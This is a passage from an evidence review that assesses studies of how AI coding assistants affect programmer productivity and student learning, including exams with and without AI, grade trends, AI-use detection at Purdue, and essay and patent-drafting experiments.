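| Learning, no AI in the exam | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

The productivity estimate is positive but covers very different situations. The effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory effect was statistically significant. The variance between settings was 0.22, which implies that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 1.3. Studies with a lower risk of bias gave smaller effects (0.08, against 0.50 for the rest), though this difference could be due to chance.

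The Codex trial was one of the two studies that raised the productivity estimate most. Maier and colleagues counted the children's faster writing as a productivity gain, so their average combines 12-year-olds doing exercises with the developers in METR's first trial. When they left out one study at a time, the estimate never fell below 0.24, so the overall gain doesn't depend on the children.

Maier and colleagues also found that the estimate stayed about the same as they added newer studies, and suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. This is doubtful because six of the 14 studies tested tools built on GPT-3 or Codex, and a study published in 2025 may have tested a model from 2021. METR's recent data, though flawed, suggest larger gains from newer tools.

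### Exams with and without AI

The overall learning estimate of 0.14 is hard to interpret because it averages two kinds of studies. In three studies, the students who had learned with AI could also use it in the exam, and they did much better than the comparison group. In the other seven, nobody had AI in the exam, and the students who had learned with it did about as well as the comparison group. Whether AI was allowed in the exam accounted for 45% of the variation between the studies.

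When only one group can use AI in the exam, that group can score higher even if it has learned nothing. The effect of 0.76 therefore does not show that practicing with AI made the students better, even at working with AI. To test that, researchers would have to let a group that had learned without AI use it in the exam, and compare the two groups' scores.

The overall average also depends on how many studies of each type researchers ran. Three of the 11 effect sizes came from exams with AI. If six had, the overall estimate would have been about 0.4, and the result might have been summarized as AI improving learning, even though students would have learned exactly the same amount. Readers of a positive headline about AI in programming courses therefore need to know what students could use in the test. This also matters for results from whole courses, where grades often combine homework done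 with AI and exams done without it.

The 0.76 has some value, because if graduates will always have AI at work, an employer may care more about what they can do with it. But AI could largely do these exercises by itself, and an employer has little reason to pay someone to pass on its answers. Someone who supervises AI needs the abilities that the exams without AI tested.

### "No significant effect" is not "no effect"

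The interval around the −0.06 contains zero but is too wide to show that AI is harmless to learning. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, it runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of nearly 4. A loss of 5 points would lower many students' results by a grade. A single trial would need about 1,500 students to estimate the effect to within 0.1 SD either way.

An average near zero can also result from real effects that cancel out. After allowing for the exam rule, the variance between studies was still about 0.14, a standard deviation of roughly 0.37. If the true effects follow a bell curve with that spread around −0.06, AI would lower scores by more than 0.2 SD in about a third of settings and raise them by more than 0.2 SD in about a quarter. These shares are very uncertain with so few studies, but the range fits the individual trials, in which AI lowered scores considerably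 when students could paste and submit, and little or not at all when teachers built further work around it. Teachers have some control over which of these settings their students are in, so the reasons for the differences are more useful to them than the average.

### Limits of the pooled evidence

Ten studies with 1,069 learners are a thin basis for these conclusions, and seven of the studies lasted less than ten weeks. Maier and colleagues rated six of the ten at high or critical risk of bias, including the Codex trial and all three studies that allowed AI in the exam. The size of the 0.76 effect is therefore especially doubtful, although its direction is hardly surprising. The researchers excluded another 25 reports on productivity or learning because they gave too few statistics. They requested the missing numbers for otherwise suitable studies but did not get what they needed for any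 of them.

All but two of the learning studies relied mainly on OpenAI models. The search closed on December 5, 2025, so it could not include experiments from 2026. The pool also contains little evidence on coding agents, which Maier and colleagues list among the tools that researchers still need to compare.

By a rough calculation, adding the 48-hour result (−0.77) and the Munich trial (about −0.04) would move the pooled estimate for exams without AI from −0.06 to about −0.12. The interval would run from roughly −0.4 to +0.15, assuming the variance between studies stays the same. Adding the Trio experiment as well would bring the estimate to about −0.17, with an interval that still just includes zero.

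## Grades, exams and practice records since ChatGPT

The experiments with beginners lasted from an hour to a few weeks, and most involved a few dozen people. Universities and programming websites have records that cover thousands of people over many years, including years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. These records come from real courses with grades at stake. But students were not randomly assigned to use AI, and most of the records do not show who used it, so no single set of records can prove that AI caused a change. In the same years, students were also returning from pandemic teaching and teachers were changing how they graded.

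### Failing grades at Berkeley

In spring 2026, 35.3% of students in CS 10, an introductory computing course at the University of California, Berkeley, received an F, as did 10.6% in CS 61A, the first course for computer science majors. The student newspaper, The Daily Californian, reported these figures from department data, and Hoodline's *Berkeley CS Fail Surge Blamed On Bots And Broken Math* (2026) repeats them. The rate in both courses had been under 10% in the two previous springs, so it rose by at least 25 percentage points in CS 10 but may have risen only slightly in CS 61A. More students than usual also withdrew, so the failure rates probably understate how many students were struggling.

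People have blamed the rise in Fs on penalties for cheating, reliance on AI, weak mathematics and understaffing. According to Hoodline, the CS 10 syllabus warns that cheating can earn an automatic F. An F given as a penalty is evidence that a student broke the rules, but it is little evidence of how well the student can program. Penalties could explain the whole rise only if the teachers had failed about a quarter of the class for cheating.

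Reliance on AI would instead produce students who do well on homework and then fail the exams. Some evidence supports weak mathematics as an explanation. *UC students are increasingly failing introductory math courses* (Bendell, 2026) reports that the number of first-year students failing introductory mathematics across the University of California doubled in five years. Weak mathematics could help explain why 16.8% failed EECS 127, a mathematical course on optimization. It fits CS 10 less well, because that course needs little mathematics and its failure rate jumped within a year. Understaffing is hard to separate from reliance on AI, because students who cannot get help from a teaching assistant may ask a chatbot.

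Failure rates alone don't show which explanation is right, especially since some Berkeley classes changed their grading schemes or dropped large projects during the term. To find out, the department would need to exclude the Fs it gave as penalties and compare each student's homework with their exams. Researchers at Purdue University have made this kind of comparison.

### AI-like homework and exam scores at Purdue

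In *Argus*, Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) studied a C programming course over six springs, 2020 and 2022 to 2026, with the same instructor and similar assignments. Students worked on a university server that saved a copy of their program each time they tested it. The Argus tool searches these copies for signs of AI use and gives each student an H-score.

The H-score rises when a program contains features the course has not taught. For example, an AI might label a function `inline`, which can make large programs run faster but is useless in a short exercise. Features that many students use count for less, since the assignment probably calls for them. The score also rises when a student finishes unusually quickly for the length of the assignment, or when at least 30 new lines appear at a rate of 15 or more a minute, which suggests pasting.

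Innocent students can score highly. A student who has programmed before may use features the course has not yet taught, and one who writes in another editor will paste in large pieces of their own work. Staff reviewed the 150 highest scorers in spring 2026 and found too little evidence against four of them, some of whom had pasted text from the assignment itself.

The score can also miss AI use, for instance if a student retypes the AI's code slowly or asks for code that uses only what the course has covered. Racovan and colleagues chose the warning signs from code that leading models wrote for old assignments. The tool dates from 2026, so it may be worse at detecting code that weaker models wrote in 2023.

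Students took their exams on paper, in person and under supervision. The researchers calculated the correlation, r, between students' average H-scores and their exam results. r is 0 when the two are unrelated and −1 when they have a perfect linear relationship in which exam scores fall as H-scores rise.

| Spring | Average H-score | Correlation with exam scores (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.161 (first midterm only) |
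| 2022 | 0.5 | near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.244 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.450 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.537 |

In spring 2026 the correlation between H-score and exam score was −0.518 on the first midterm and −0.522 on the second. A student with an H-score one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about half a standard deviation below average on either midterm. The correlation was weaker on the final exam (−0.311), which involved less coding.

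In 2020, before AI could do the homework, the tool gave almost nobody a high H-score, so there was little for exam results to correlate with. This is the main reason the early correlations were near zero, so the change from 0.161 to about −0.52 does not mean that AI became more harmful over these years.

Staff also reviewed students' work by hand in spring 2026 and found strong evidence of AI use for 267 of the 584 students (45.7%) who took the first midterm. The flagged students averaged 61.9% across the three exams, and the others averaged 73.5%. Students with only one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, those with five averaged 59.0%, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4%. With AI use as common as this review found, punished cheating could plausibly account for much of the rise in Berkeley's CS 10.

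This pattern could mean that more AI use does more harm, but students who are already struggling also have more reason to use AI every week. The H-score also averages all 13 assignments, including those due after the first midterm. A bad score in February could have led to more AI use in April, which cannot have affected the February score.

By a rough calculation, weak preparation probably explains some of the link between AI use and exam scores, but not all of it. If AI had no effect on learning and weaker students used it more, the correlation between AI use and scores would equal the correlation between preparation and AI use multiplied by the correlation between preparation and scores. To produce the −0.52 that Racovan and colleagues found, both would need a strength of about 0.72, which is very high for data about students. More ordinary values of −0.4 and 0.6 would give −0.24, a little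 under half of that. Motivation and lack of time could explain more of the link.

Even before AI, students who copied their homework did worse in exams. In *Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI*, Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2024) studied an introductory Python course at the University of Illinois in fall 2022 and spring 2023, just before and just after ChatGPT spread. They looked for signs of copying, such as untaught syntax and needless comments. These signs were a tenth as common in supervised exams as in homework, so the researchers estimated that about a tenth of the suspicious homework answers were the students' own. An increase of 25 percentage points in a student's share of suspicious answers predicted a final exam score about 10% lower. The drop was no greater in the ChatGPT semester than in the one before, when students relied more on websites such as Chegg. The harm seems to come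 from skipping practice, whatever the source of the answer, and AI has made skipping it free and easy.

AI use is not always linked to poor results. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) describes a course that allowed AI and tested students with written quizzes based on their homework. Students' estimates of how much they used AI had almost no correlation with their scores on the first assignment (0.090) or the quiz based on it (0.012). Self-reports are imprecise, which weakens any correlation. But the difference from Purdue would also make sense if students of every level use AI when a course allows it, while struggling students are more likely to use it when it is banned.

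### One unchanged assignment at Carnegie Mellon

Courses change their assignments from year to year, which makes it hard to compare students before and after ChatGPT. *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using one task that stayed essentially the same for ten semesters, from fall 2020 to spring 2025. Students in a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University had to find the most influential users in a network of Twitter accounts, which takes as few as 40 new lines of code. They could submit as often as they liked and got an automatic score each time. The course banned AI for this work. The study covers 2,066 submissions from 721 enrollments. Nearly all the students were in graduate school, so they were not beginners.

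The researchers measured how many lines each student changed from one submission to the next. A student who fixes a faulty line changes only that line, while a chatbot asked to fix it may return the whole program with new comments and formatting. After fall 2022, the number of lines changed per submission roughly tripled. The total per student also rose, though the paper gives this increase as nearly tenfold in one place and 500% (sixfold) in another. The median number of submissions went from two to three, and final programs became longer. From spring 2024, each new submission also improved the score by less.

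Almost everyone got full marks in the end, both before and after ChatGPT, so the task's score could not have shown a rise or a fall in skill. Scores on all the individual projects fell slightly, while team project scores rose, perhaps because AI did some of the team's work.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that some students over-relied on AI and learned less. The evidence that students used AI is fairly good, since the edits grew soon after ChatGPT's release and look like those chatbots make. The evidence that they learned less is weak. Students who changed more lines had slightly lower scores on the individual projects (r = −0.16), but this was already true before ChatGPT, and differences in editing account for less than 3% of the variation in scores. The study also did not compare the homework with a supervised exam. And because the task never changed, some students may have obtained solutions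 from earlier classes, which the researchers could not check.

### More A grades, but mostly in courses with writing

If students hand in better homework than they could produce alone, grades should rise where homework counts most. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) tested this using about 507,000 fall grades from 2018 to 2025, covering 319 courses in 84 departments at a large public university in Texas. An AI model extracted the required tasks from each course's fall 2022 syllabus, written before ChatGPT's release, and Chirikov calculated what share were writing or coding. He then compared how grades changed after 2022 in courses with higher and lower shares, a method called difference-in-differences. Before ChatGPT, grades in the two groups had moved together.

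The share of A grades, which averaged 44% at the start, rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks than in one with none. In the average course, 24% of the tasks were writing or coding, which implies a rise of about 3 points (0.24 × 13).

Nearly all of the rise came from courses where homework made up more than 30% of the grade. In courses where it counted for less, the estimated effect was 1.7 points and not statistically significant. Chirikov argues that if AI had helped students learn, or if better students had moved into these courses, grades would also have risen in courses that relied on exams. That is a good argument against a general improvement in learning, but it does not show that students learned less, because he had no separate measure of what they could do without AI.

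The study is also much better evidence about essays than about coding. Only 6.6% of the courses had any coding task, and coding made up about 1% of all tasks. For coding alone, Chirikov estimated a rise of 3 points in A grades with a standard error of 13, which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 22 points to a rise of about 28.

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no clear rise in grades at the University of Michigan. The study analyzed 72,730 course offerings from 2016 to 2025, comparing courses by how much of the grade came from work that students could do with AI out of the teacher's sight. During the pandemic, courses relied more on such work and probably graded more leniently. AI had no detectable effect if the pandemic's effects on grades had ended by the time ChatGPT appeared,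 and a small positive effect if they had persisted. In either case, the study ruled out an average effect above 0.11 points on a four-point scale, which is less than half the step from B− to B.

The Michigan and Texas results are closer than the studies' conclusions suggest. On a common scale, the Michigan estimates are generally smaller than those from Texas and an earlier Israeli study, but mostly not distinguishable from them. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also found that teachers had been moving marks away from take-home work since before ChatGPT, as courses returned to their pre-pandemic form. Stable grades may therefore partly reflect changes in the courses, not only unchanged student behavior.

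### Homework as evidence of learning

A homework mark is evidence of skill only if the student did the work and more skilled students tend to get higher marks. AI has made both conditions less likely to hold. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) proposes two measures of this effect that apply equally well to programming. One is the difference between a student's average homework score and exam score. The other is the rank correlation between homework and exam scores, which shows how closely the ranking of students on homework matches their ranking on exams.

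Suppose four students score 50, 62, 71 and 85 on an exam. Before AI, their homework scores were 60, 70, 80 and 90, in the same order, so the rank correlation was 1 and a teacher could have predicted who would struggle. With AI, their homework scores are 96, 98, 95 and 97. The average gap between homework and exam scores has grown from 8 points to 29.5, and the rank correlation has fallen to 0, so the teacher can no longer tell from the homework who needs help.

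The exam scores in this example are the same in both cases, so the students learned just as much. Homework can stop being useful evidence without any loss of learning, so a widening gap between homework and exam scores does not prove that students are learning less. But a teacher who cannot see that a student is struggling will not step in before the exam.

Grades can also rise or fall when homework becomes weaker evidence of what students know, depending on how much it counts. A student who has AI do her homework might score 95 on it and 45 on the exams. If homework is worth 60% of the grade, she finishes with 75. If it is worth 20%, she finishes with 55 and may fail. Delegating homework could therefore produce more As in Texas courses that rely on homework and more Fs in a course that relies on exams.

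Overall course grades have remained more reliable than homework grades. At Michigan, students' pre-university test scores still predicted their course grades about as well as before ChatGPT, even in the courses most exposed to AI. Some teachers have changed their grading without waiting for clearer evidence. *Online exams are now a waste of time* (Cawley, 2026) reports that one Berkeley professor has stopped grading homework.

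### Practice histories of competitive programmers

How a program was written may reveal more about its author than the finished program does. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) examined the practice histories, from 2018 to 2025, of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people solve programming problems and compete for a chess-style rating. Anyone can use AI for practice on the site, and the contests are unsupervised. Yao linked 2,480 of the users to the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, or the International Olympiad in Informatics, for school students. These finals are normally held in person, and contestants cannot use AI.

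These people are much more skilled than typical first-year students, since even the other 7,939 users had all reached a Codeforces rating of at least 1,400. The study can show how AI may affect people who choose to practice hard for years, but not how it may affect someone who has to pass a course.

Yao could not see who used AI, so he inferred it from three patterns. A person who submits an AI's solution should more often succeed on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per solved problem, and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. He combined these patterns into a single measure, in which a stronger "signature" means that a person's practice looks more like AI use.

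Users who entered their first rated contest after GitHub Copilot appeared in June 2021 moved toward the signature of AI use more than users who started between 2015 and 2018. Their share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by about 6 percentage points more. But this is poor evidence of AI use. The groups' habits were already diverging before ChatGPT, and none changed abruptly when it appeared. At the same stage of their careers, users who started just before Copilot had almost the same first-attempt rate as those who started after it. The gap was also widest on fairly hard problems, although AI would be most likely to solve easy ones on the first attempt. Changing habits in competitive programming may explain much of the shift.

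Yao then compared the signature with changes in rating among the 6,690 users who stayed active after ChatGPT's release.

| Group | Users | Change in rating gain per unit of signature | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not linked to a supervised contest | 5,283 | −12.2 points | below 0.0001 |
| Linked to a supervised contest | 1,407 | −2.4 points | 0.58 |

In the first group, a signature one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average 300-point gain. The association was strongest among the newest users and close to zero among the longest-standing ones, as one would expect if it came from practicing with AI.

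The difference between the groups is barely significant (p = 0.048) and depends on who stayed active. Among contestants, 43% dropped out of the sample, compared with 34% of other users. When Yao relaxed the activity requirement, the contestants also showed a significant loss. Users who moved further toward the signature over time gained no less than others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI practice itself holds people back. Ratings are also an imperfect measure of unassisted performance, because Codeforces did not ban AI in its contests until September 2024 and cannot enforce the ban.

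The ICPC is a better test of what people can do without AI. Among contestants who started after Copilot's release, those whose practice had moved further toward the signature were on teams that solved slightly more problems in 2023 to 2025. Each standard deviation of shift was associated with about 0.16 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8. The sample is only 67 people, and the scores are for teams, so a contestant could benefit from strong teammates. The association is not quite significant (p = 0.055), but it differs significantly from the one for contestants who started before 2019 (p = 0.028).

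Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice, while others practice just as hard and use it for hints and checking. The two groups look alike on Codeforces, but the qualifying rounds for the supervised contests remove people who cannot program alone. Among those who remain, more AI use would mean more help with practice. This would account for both results, and it agrees with the experiments in which learners did better when they had to explain the AI's code or change it themselves. Coaching is another possible explanation, since university teams train with coaches and chosen problem sets, which could protect their skills however they use AI.

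Even if Yao is right, his data cannot show why the successful contestants practiced as they did. They may have worked hard because they knew they would have to compete without AI, or they might have done so anyway. This matters for teaching because a supervised exam would improve learning in the first case but only reveal who had learned in the second.

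## An essay-writing experiment in which AI access helped learning

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people writing code, so it cannot show whether coding is a special case. Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment outside programming and got the opposite result to the Trio experiment. They asked college students to study a technical topic and write an essay about it, and the students who could use AI did better on later tests taken without it.

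### Thirty-five minutes on a new topic

Contractor and Reyes ran the experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont in spring 2025. They advertised it as a study on learning, without mentioning AI, and 211 undergraduates took part. They randomly gave each student one of three topics: carbon capture, blockchain (the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin) or CRISPR (a method of editing genes). Most students knew little about their topic and scored about 30% on an opening test.

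The students then had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. One task was to pick the two most important differences between CRISPR and older gene-editing methods and explain why they mattered. Everyone received a short introductory text and could search the web. Students worked in two computer rooms at a time, and those in one room, chosen at random, could also use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, which was already open on their computers. Two supervisors watched each room.

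Immediately afterward, the students took a five-question multiple-choice test without help. About a week later, 205 of them came back, answered ten more questions and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without help. Nobody had told them to expect more tests, and only 5% had looked anything up in the meantime.

| Measure | No-AI group's average | AI group's lead | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
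| Test, same day | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| Essay, same day (AI allowed) | 5.5 out of 10 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.024 |
| Test, a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 | 0.068 |
| Essay, a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.083 |

ChatGPT wrote part of some of the first essays, so the lead on that essay is not evidence of learning. The other three rows show unassisted performance. About a third of the students who could use ChatGPT did not. Contractor and Reyes estimate larger test gains for those who did, of 0.41 SD on the day and 0.30 SD a week later.

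These gains are uncertain. On a five-question test, 7.2 points is about a third of a question. The AI group also broke the rules of the first test more often, for instance by looking up answers. Leaving out the students who admitted this reduces the same-day effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Supervisors saw no cheating in the second session and no student admitted any, so cheating is less likely to have distorted the later results. However, those results narrowly miss the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

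The essay grades are less reliable than the test scores. In an earlier version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes reported that essay quality changed little while students had AI, but in the October 2026 version they report the 0.34 SD gain. The students had already written their essays, so the difference presumably comes from the grading or the analysis.

### Explaining, writing or both

A research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and sorted them by use. Of the students who used ChatGPT, 61% only worked with it, for example by asking it to explain an idea or comment on a draft. Another 9% only had it write for them, 27% did both, and the rest chatted about something else. The table compares each group with the whole no-AI group, in standard deviations.

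| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Test, same day | Essay, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with it | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Had it write for them | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |

The students who had ChatGPT write for them submitted by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. Those who did both lost most of their lead on the essay but stayed slightly ahead. They also had the highest test scores of any group on the day, which is a reason not to treat all delegation as harmful.

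Seven students are too few to support a conclusion about delegation. The 95% confidence interval around their later essay result runs from about −1.0 to +0.7 SD. When Contractor and Reyes had an AI model sort the same conversations, it put 18 students in the delegating group. The seven also knew more at the start, answering 43% of the opening questions correctly, compared with 27% for the students who only worked with ChatGPT. As in the Trio experiment, people chose how to use the tool, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the measured effect of access.

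### Study time and learning per minute

AI can change how much students learn by two routes. It can change how long they study, and it can change how much they learn in the same time. Contractor and Reyes designed their experiment to isolate the second:

```
amount learned = minutes of study × amount learned per minute
```

Both groups spent about 32 or 33 of their 35 minutes on the task. The AI group spent slightly less time writing and slightly more reading and searching, a shift of under two minutes. Between the opening test and the same-day test, the no-AI group gained 26 percentage points and the AI group gained 33, or about 29% more per minute. These gains are rough estimates because the two tests used different questions.

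At that rate, a student who used AI to finish more than seven minutes early would have learned less than a student without it. Students in the experiment had little reason to finish early because they could not leave until 50 minutes after the start, whereas a student at home can stop whenever the essay is done. Contractor and Reyes therefore warn against concluding that widespread use of AI will raise learning.

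In the New South Wales programming experiment, the students with ChatGPT learned less because they stopped studying sooner. In the Trio experiment, the two groups worked for almost the same time, so nearly all of the AI group's loss came from learning less per minute.

The instruction to work fast therefore cannot have hurt the Trio participants mainly by shortening their study time, though it may have changed how they used that time. Their pay did not depend on the quiz, whereas for each correct test answer and each point on their essays, the essay students earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. Neither experiment varied the pay or the instructions, so nobody knows how much of the difference in results is due to them.

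### The kind of knowledge and the type of test

The essay students were learning facts and ideas about a topic, while the Trio participants were learning to use a tool. That difference may matter, but the 14 randomized trials that Contractor and Reyes collected don't show a clean split in which AI helps people acquire knowledge and harms them when they need to acquire a skill. All of the trials gave an unassisted test to students who had learned with AI and students who had learned without it, and the average effect of AI was +0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29).

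The estimates from the three coding trials range from −0.07 to +0.42 SD, and those from medicine and dentistry from −0.07 to +0.67. The largest medical gain came from dental students learning operating skills, which the researchers tested in virtual reality. ChatGPT could explain a procedure but could not carry it out. In a trial with Turkish high-school students, the AI could do the mathematics exercises itself, and students with ordinary GPT-4 scored 0.19 SD lower on the exam than those without AI. With a version that gave hints instead of answers, the difference was only 0.01 SD. Whether AI can do the practice for the student seems to matter more than whether the subject consists of facts or skills. However, the collection includes only trials with students, which excludes the Trio experiment, so coding may look safer here than it is.

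The type of test could also explain part of the difference. Contractor and Reyes gave their students nothing like the debugging questions, where the Trio gap was widest. They could have asked students to find a mistake in an explanation of CRISPR. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether the AI users became better at checking AI's work, the ability that matters most in the argument about programming. The second essay did require more than recognizing the right answer. On that essay, the AI group gained most in the use of evidence and examples (0.35 SD) and least in organization (0.15 SD), perhaps because students learn to organize an argument by doing it themselves. The differences between these scores could easily be due to chance.

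### When making the product is the lesson

The essay students wrote about gene editing to learn about gene editing, and nobody was trying to teach them to write. Someone doing a programming exercise is learning to program by writing the program. Contractor and Reyes built a mathematical model that helps to show why this could matter. A student divides effort between research, meaning reading and searching, and writing. In simplified form:

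```
knowledge = a × research effort + b × writing effort
essay quality = writing effort + knowledge
the student maximizes:
  knowledge + essay quality − (research effort² + writing effort²) / 2
```

The student learns a from each unit of research and b from each unit of writing, and the last term is the burden of that effort. An AI that explains things raises a. If the AI also writes the essay, the student's effort no longer affects its quality, so her only reason to work is the knowledge she gains.

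Suppose a is 1 and AI explanations raise it to 1.5. The table gives the student's knowledge when writing teaches as much as research (b = 1) and when it teaches twice as much (b = 2).

| How the student works | Knowledge, b = 1 | Knowledge, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 12 |
| AI explains, student writes | 7.5 (+50%) | 14.5 (+21%) |
| AI explains and writes the essay | 3.25 (−35%) | 6.25 (−48%) |

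When writing teaches more, the student gains less from explanations and loses more by delegating. If every student uses AI either for explanations or to delegate, the class learns less on average than it would without AI once about 59% delegate in the first case, or 30% in the second. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured a or b for a programming course. But beginners probably learn most from writing and fixing code, which would make b high. AI would then start to do harm with fewer students delegating in an introductory programming course than in a course where students write essays to learn about another subject. The same would apply to proofs in mathematics or to a course that teaches writing.

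Two writing experiments led by Lira (2025) complicate this. People who practiced writing with an AI tool later wrote better without it than people who had practiced alone. In the second experiment, they did no better than people who had only seen an AI-written cover letter that they could not edit, so a good example seems to have taught as much as using the tool did. Readers can largely see for themselves what makes a cover letter good, but a newcomer can't tell from a correct Trio program what would go wrong without the `await`. That may be why the participants who had AI write everything learned so little from it.

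### Patent lawyers after three months

How much people learn from AI's work may also depend on what they already know. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a three-month trial that MIT economist David Autor and six Google researchers ran with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor (2025) registered a plan to give a random two-thirds of the lawyers an AI drafting tool for test tasks and their daily work. The lawyers would draft parts of a patent for a new invention, then criticize and correct two sample drafts.

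Independent attorneys scored the work without knowing who had used AI. Drafts written with AI were 0.34 SD better after 10 days and 0.38 SD better after 90 days. On day 90, the lawyers also corrected a draft without using AI. According to a Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), senior lawyers who had been using the tool did 0.45 SD better on this task than seniors who had not. Junior lawyers (under seven years' experience) showed no average gain, although AI had improved their drafts more than the seniors'. Some juniors did better than before and some did worse, so their scores were more spread out.

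Based on this, Autor told Fortune that young professionals should beware of "the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'*). The evidence about juniors is thin, though. Only 24 of them did the unaided task, and seven of those had not had the tool. With groups that small, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 SD either side of the estimate, so the tool could have helped or harmed juniors substantially. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed everything, and Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool.

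The seniors' gain is easier to interpret, because they had presumably spent three months checking AI drafts and the unaided test was also to check a draft. Similarly, an experienced developer might get better at code review by reviewing an agent's code. That would not mean that a beginner could learn the same way, or that the developer would get better at writing code.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

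Researchers observed the lawyers and the essay students for at least part of the time they worked. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, in one county in central China, who decided for themselves how to use AI. The students were surveyed in June 2025 about when they had first used AI, and about 80% had used it by then. Using 30 months of homework and exam records, the researchers compared the change in students' marks after they started using AI with the change among students who never used it.

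After six months of AI use, homework marks were 18% higher and the average time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but marks in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower on the high-school entrance exam and 18% lower on the college entrance exam.

AI seems to have reduced learning mainly by reducing study time. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished their homework faster than even the fastest non-users. AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent as long, and their marks before AI had been about average. Even if AI had raised learning per minute by 29%, as in the essay experiment, the typical user would still have learned about 10% less because they studied for 30% less time.

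But the time saved on homework was only 5% to 6% of the students' weekly study time, too little to explain a 20% fall by itself. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is an unusually valuable form of practice, and that students who had AI do their weekend assignments probably had it do other work too.

The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so a student who lost interest in school might have started using it and stopped studying at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that drops this large were very rare among students who did not use AI. Other causes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall. Teachers asked students to check when they had registered, but the dates still came from memory, and a student may wrongly remember starting to use AI around the time their marks fell. The loss in mathematics was 0.84 SD, more than four times the loss in the Turkish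 trial, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

Stronger students lost more. Losses were 24% for the top third by earlier marks and 16% for the bottom third. Prior knowledge did not protect the stronger students, though experience may have protected the senior lawyers. Losses averaged 27% in social sciences such as politics and geography, 22% in mathematics and the sciences, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Programming was not among the nine subjects. Social science homework is probably the closest of them to the essay task at Middlebury, where AI helped, so the difference in subject does not easily explain the opposite results. A more plausible explanation is that most of the Chinese students used AI to finish sooner.

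## Introductory courses that allow AI from the start and courses that delay it

The students in the Chinese county decided when to start using AI. A university can influence that decision by choosing whether students first learn to program without AI or use an AI assistant from the beginning. Teachers on both sides say they are preparing students to supervise AI at work. Each course with published results used only one of these approaches, so none provides a direct comparison.

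### A first course built around Copilot

*Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-week Python course at the University of California, San Diego, in which about 550 students used GitHub Copilot from the first week. The designers wanted to prepare students for industry, narrow the gaps between groups of students, and let beginners build larger programs on subjects they cared about. They put less emphasis on writing code from scratch and more on reading code, dividing a problem into parts, testing, and writing AI prompts.

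The first week covered functions and how to work with Copilot. Weeks 2 to 4 covered variables, conditions, loops, testing and using a debugger. Later weeks covered data, images, games and the automation of tedious tasks. In lectures, the instructors showed wrong answers from Copilot and asked students to find the fault. They encouraged students to do most of the homework without Copilot but did not forbid it, and they designed some exercises and three open-ended projects to be done with it.

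The CS1-LLM course still taught students to write code without AI. *Evaluating CS1-LLM* (Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues, February 2026 version) gives as reasons that students may later take courses that do not use AI, and that nobody yet knows how much writing code matters to becoming a good programmer.

The exams were mostly AI-free. Students took four 50-minute exams during the term, in which they worked out what code does, explained it, put scrambled lines in order and wrote short programs. Only one question, on the second exam, allowed Copilot. The login took too long because students needed their phones to confirm their identity and some had forgotten their passwords, so the instructors dropped Copilot from the next two exams. The supervised final had three parts:

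| Part of the final exam | Time | Share of the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly multiple-choice questions on reading, testing and debugging code | 90 min | 70% |
| Four programs written without Copilot | 45 min | 15% |
| One larger program written with Copilot | 45 min | 15% |

The final was worth 25% of the course grade, so the Copilot program on it counted for less than 4%. Exam questions answered without AI made up roughly half of the course grade.

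### What the Copilot students could do

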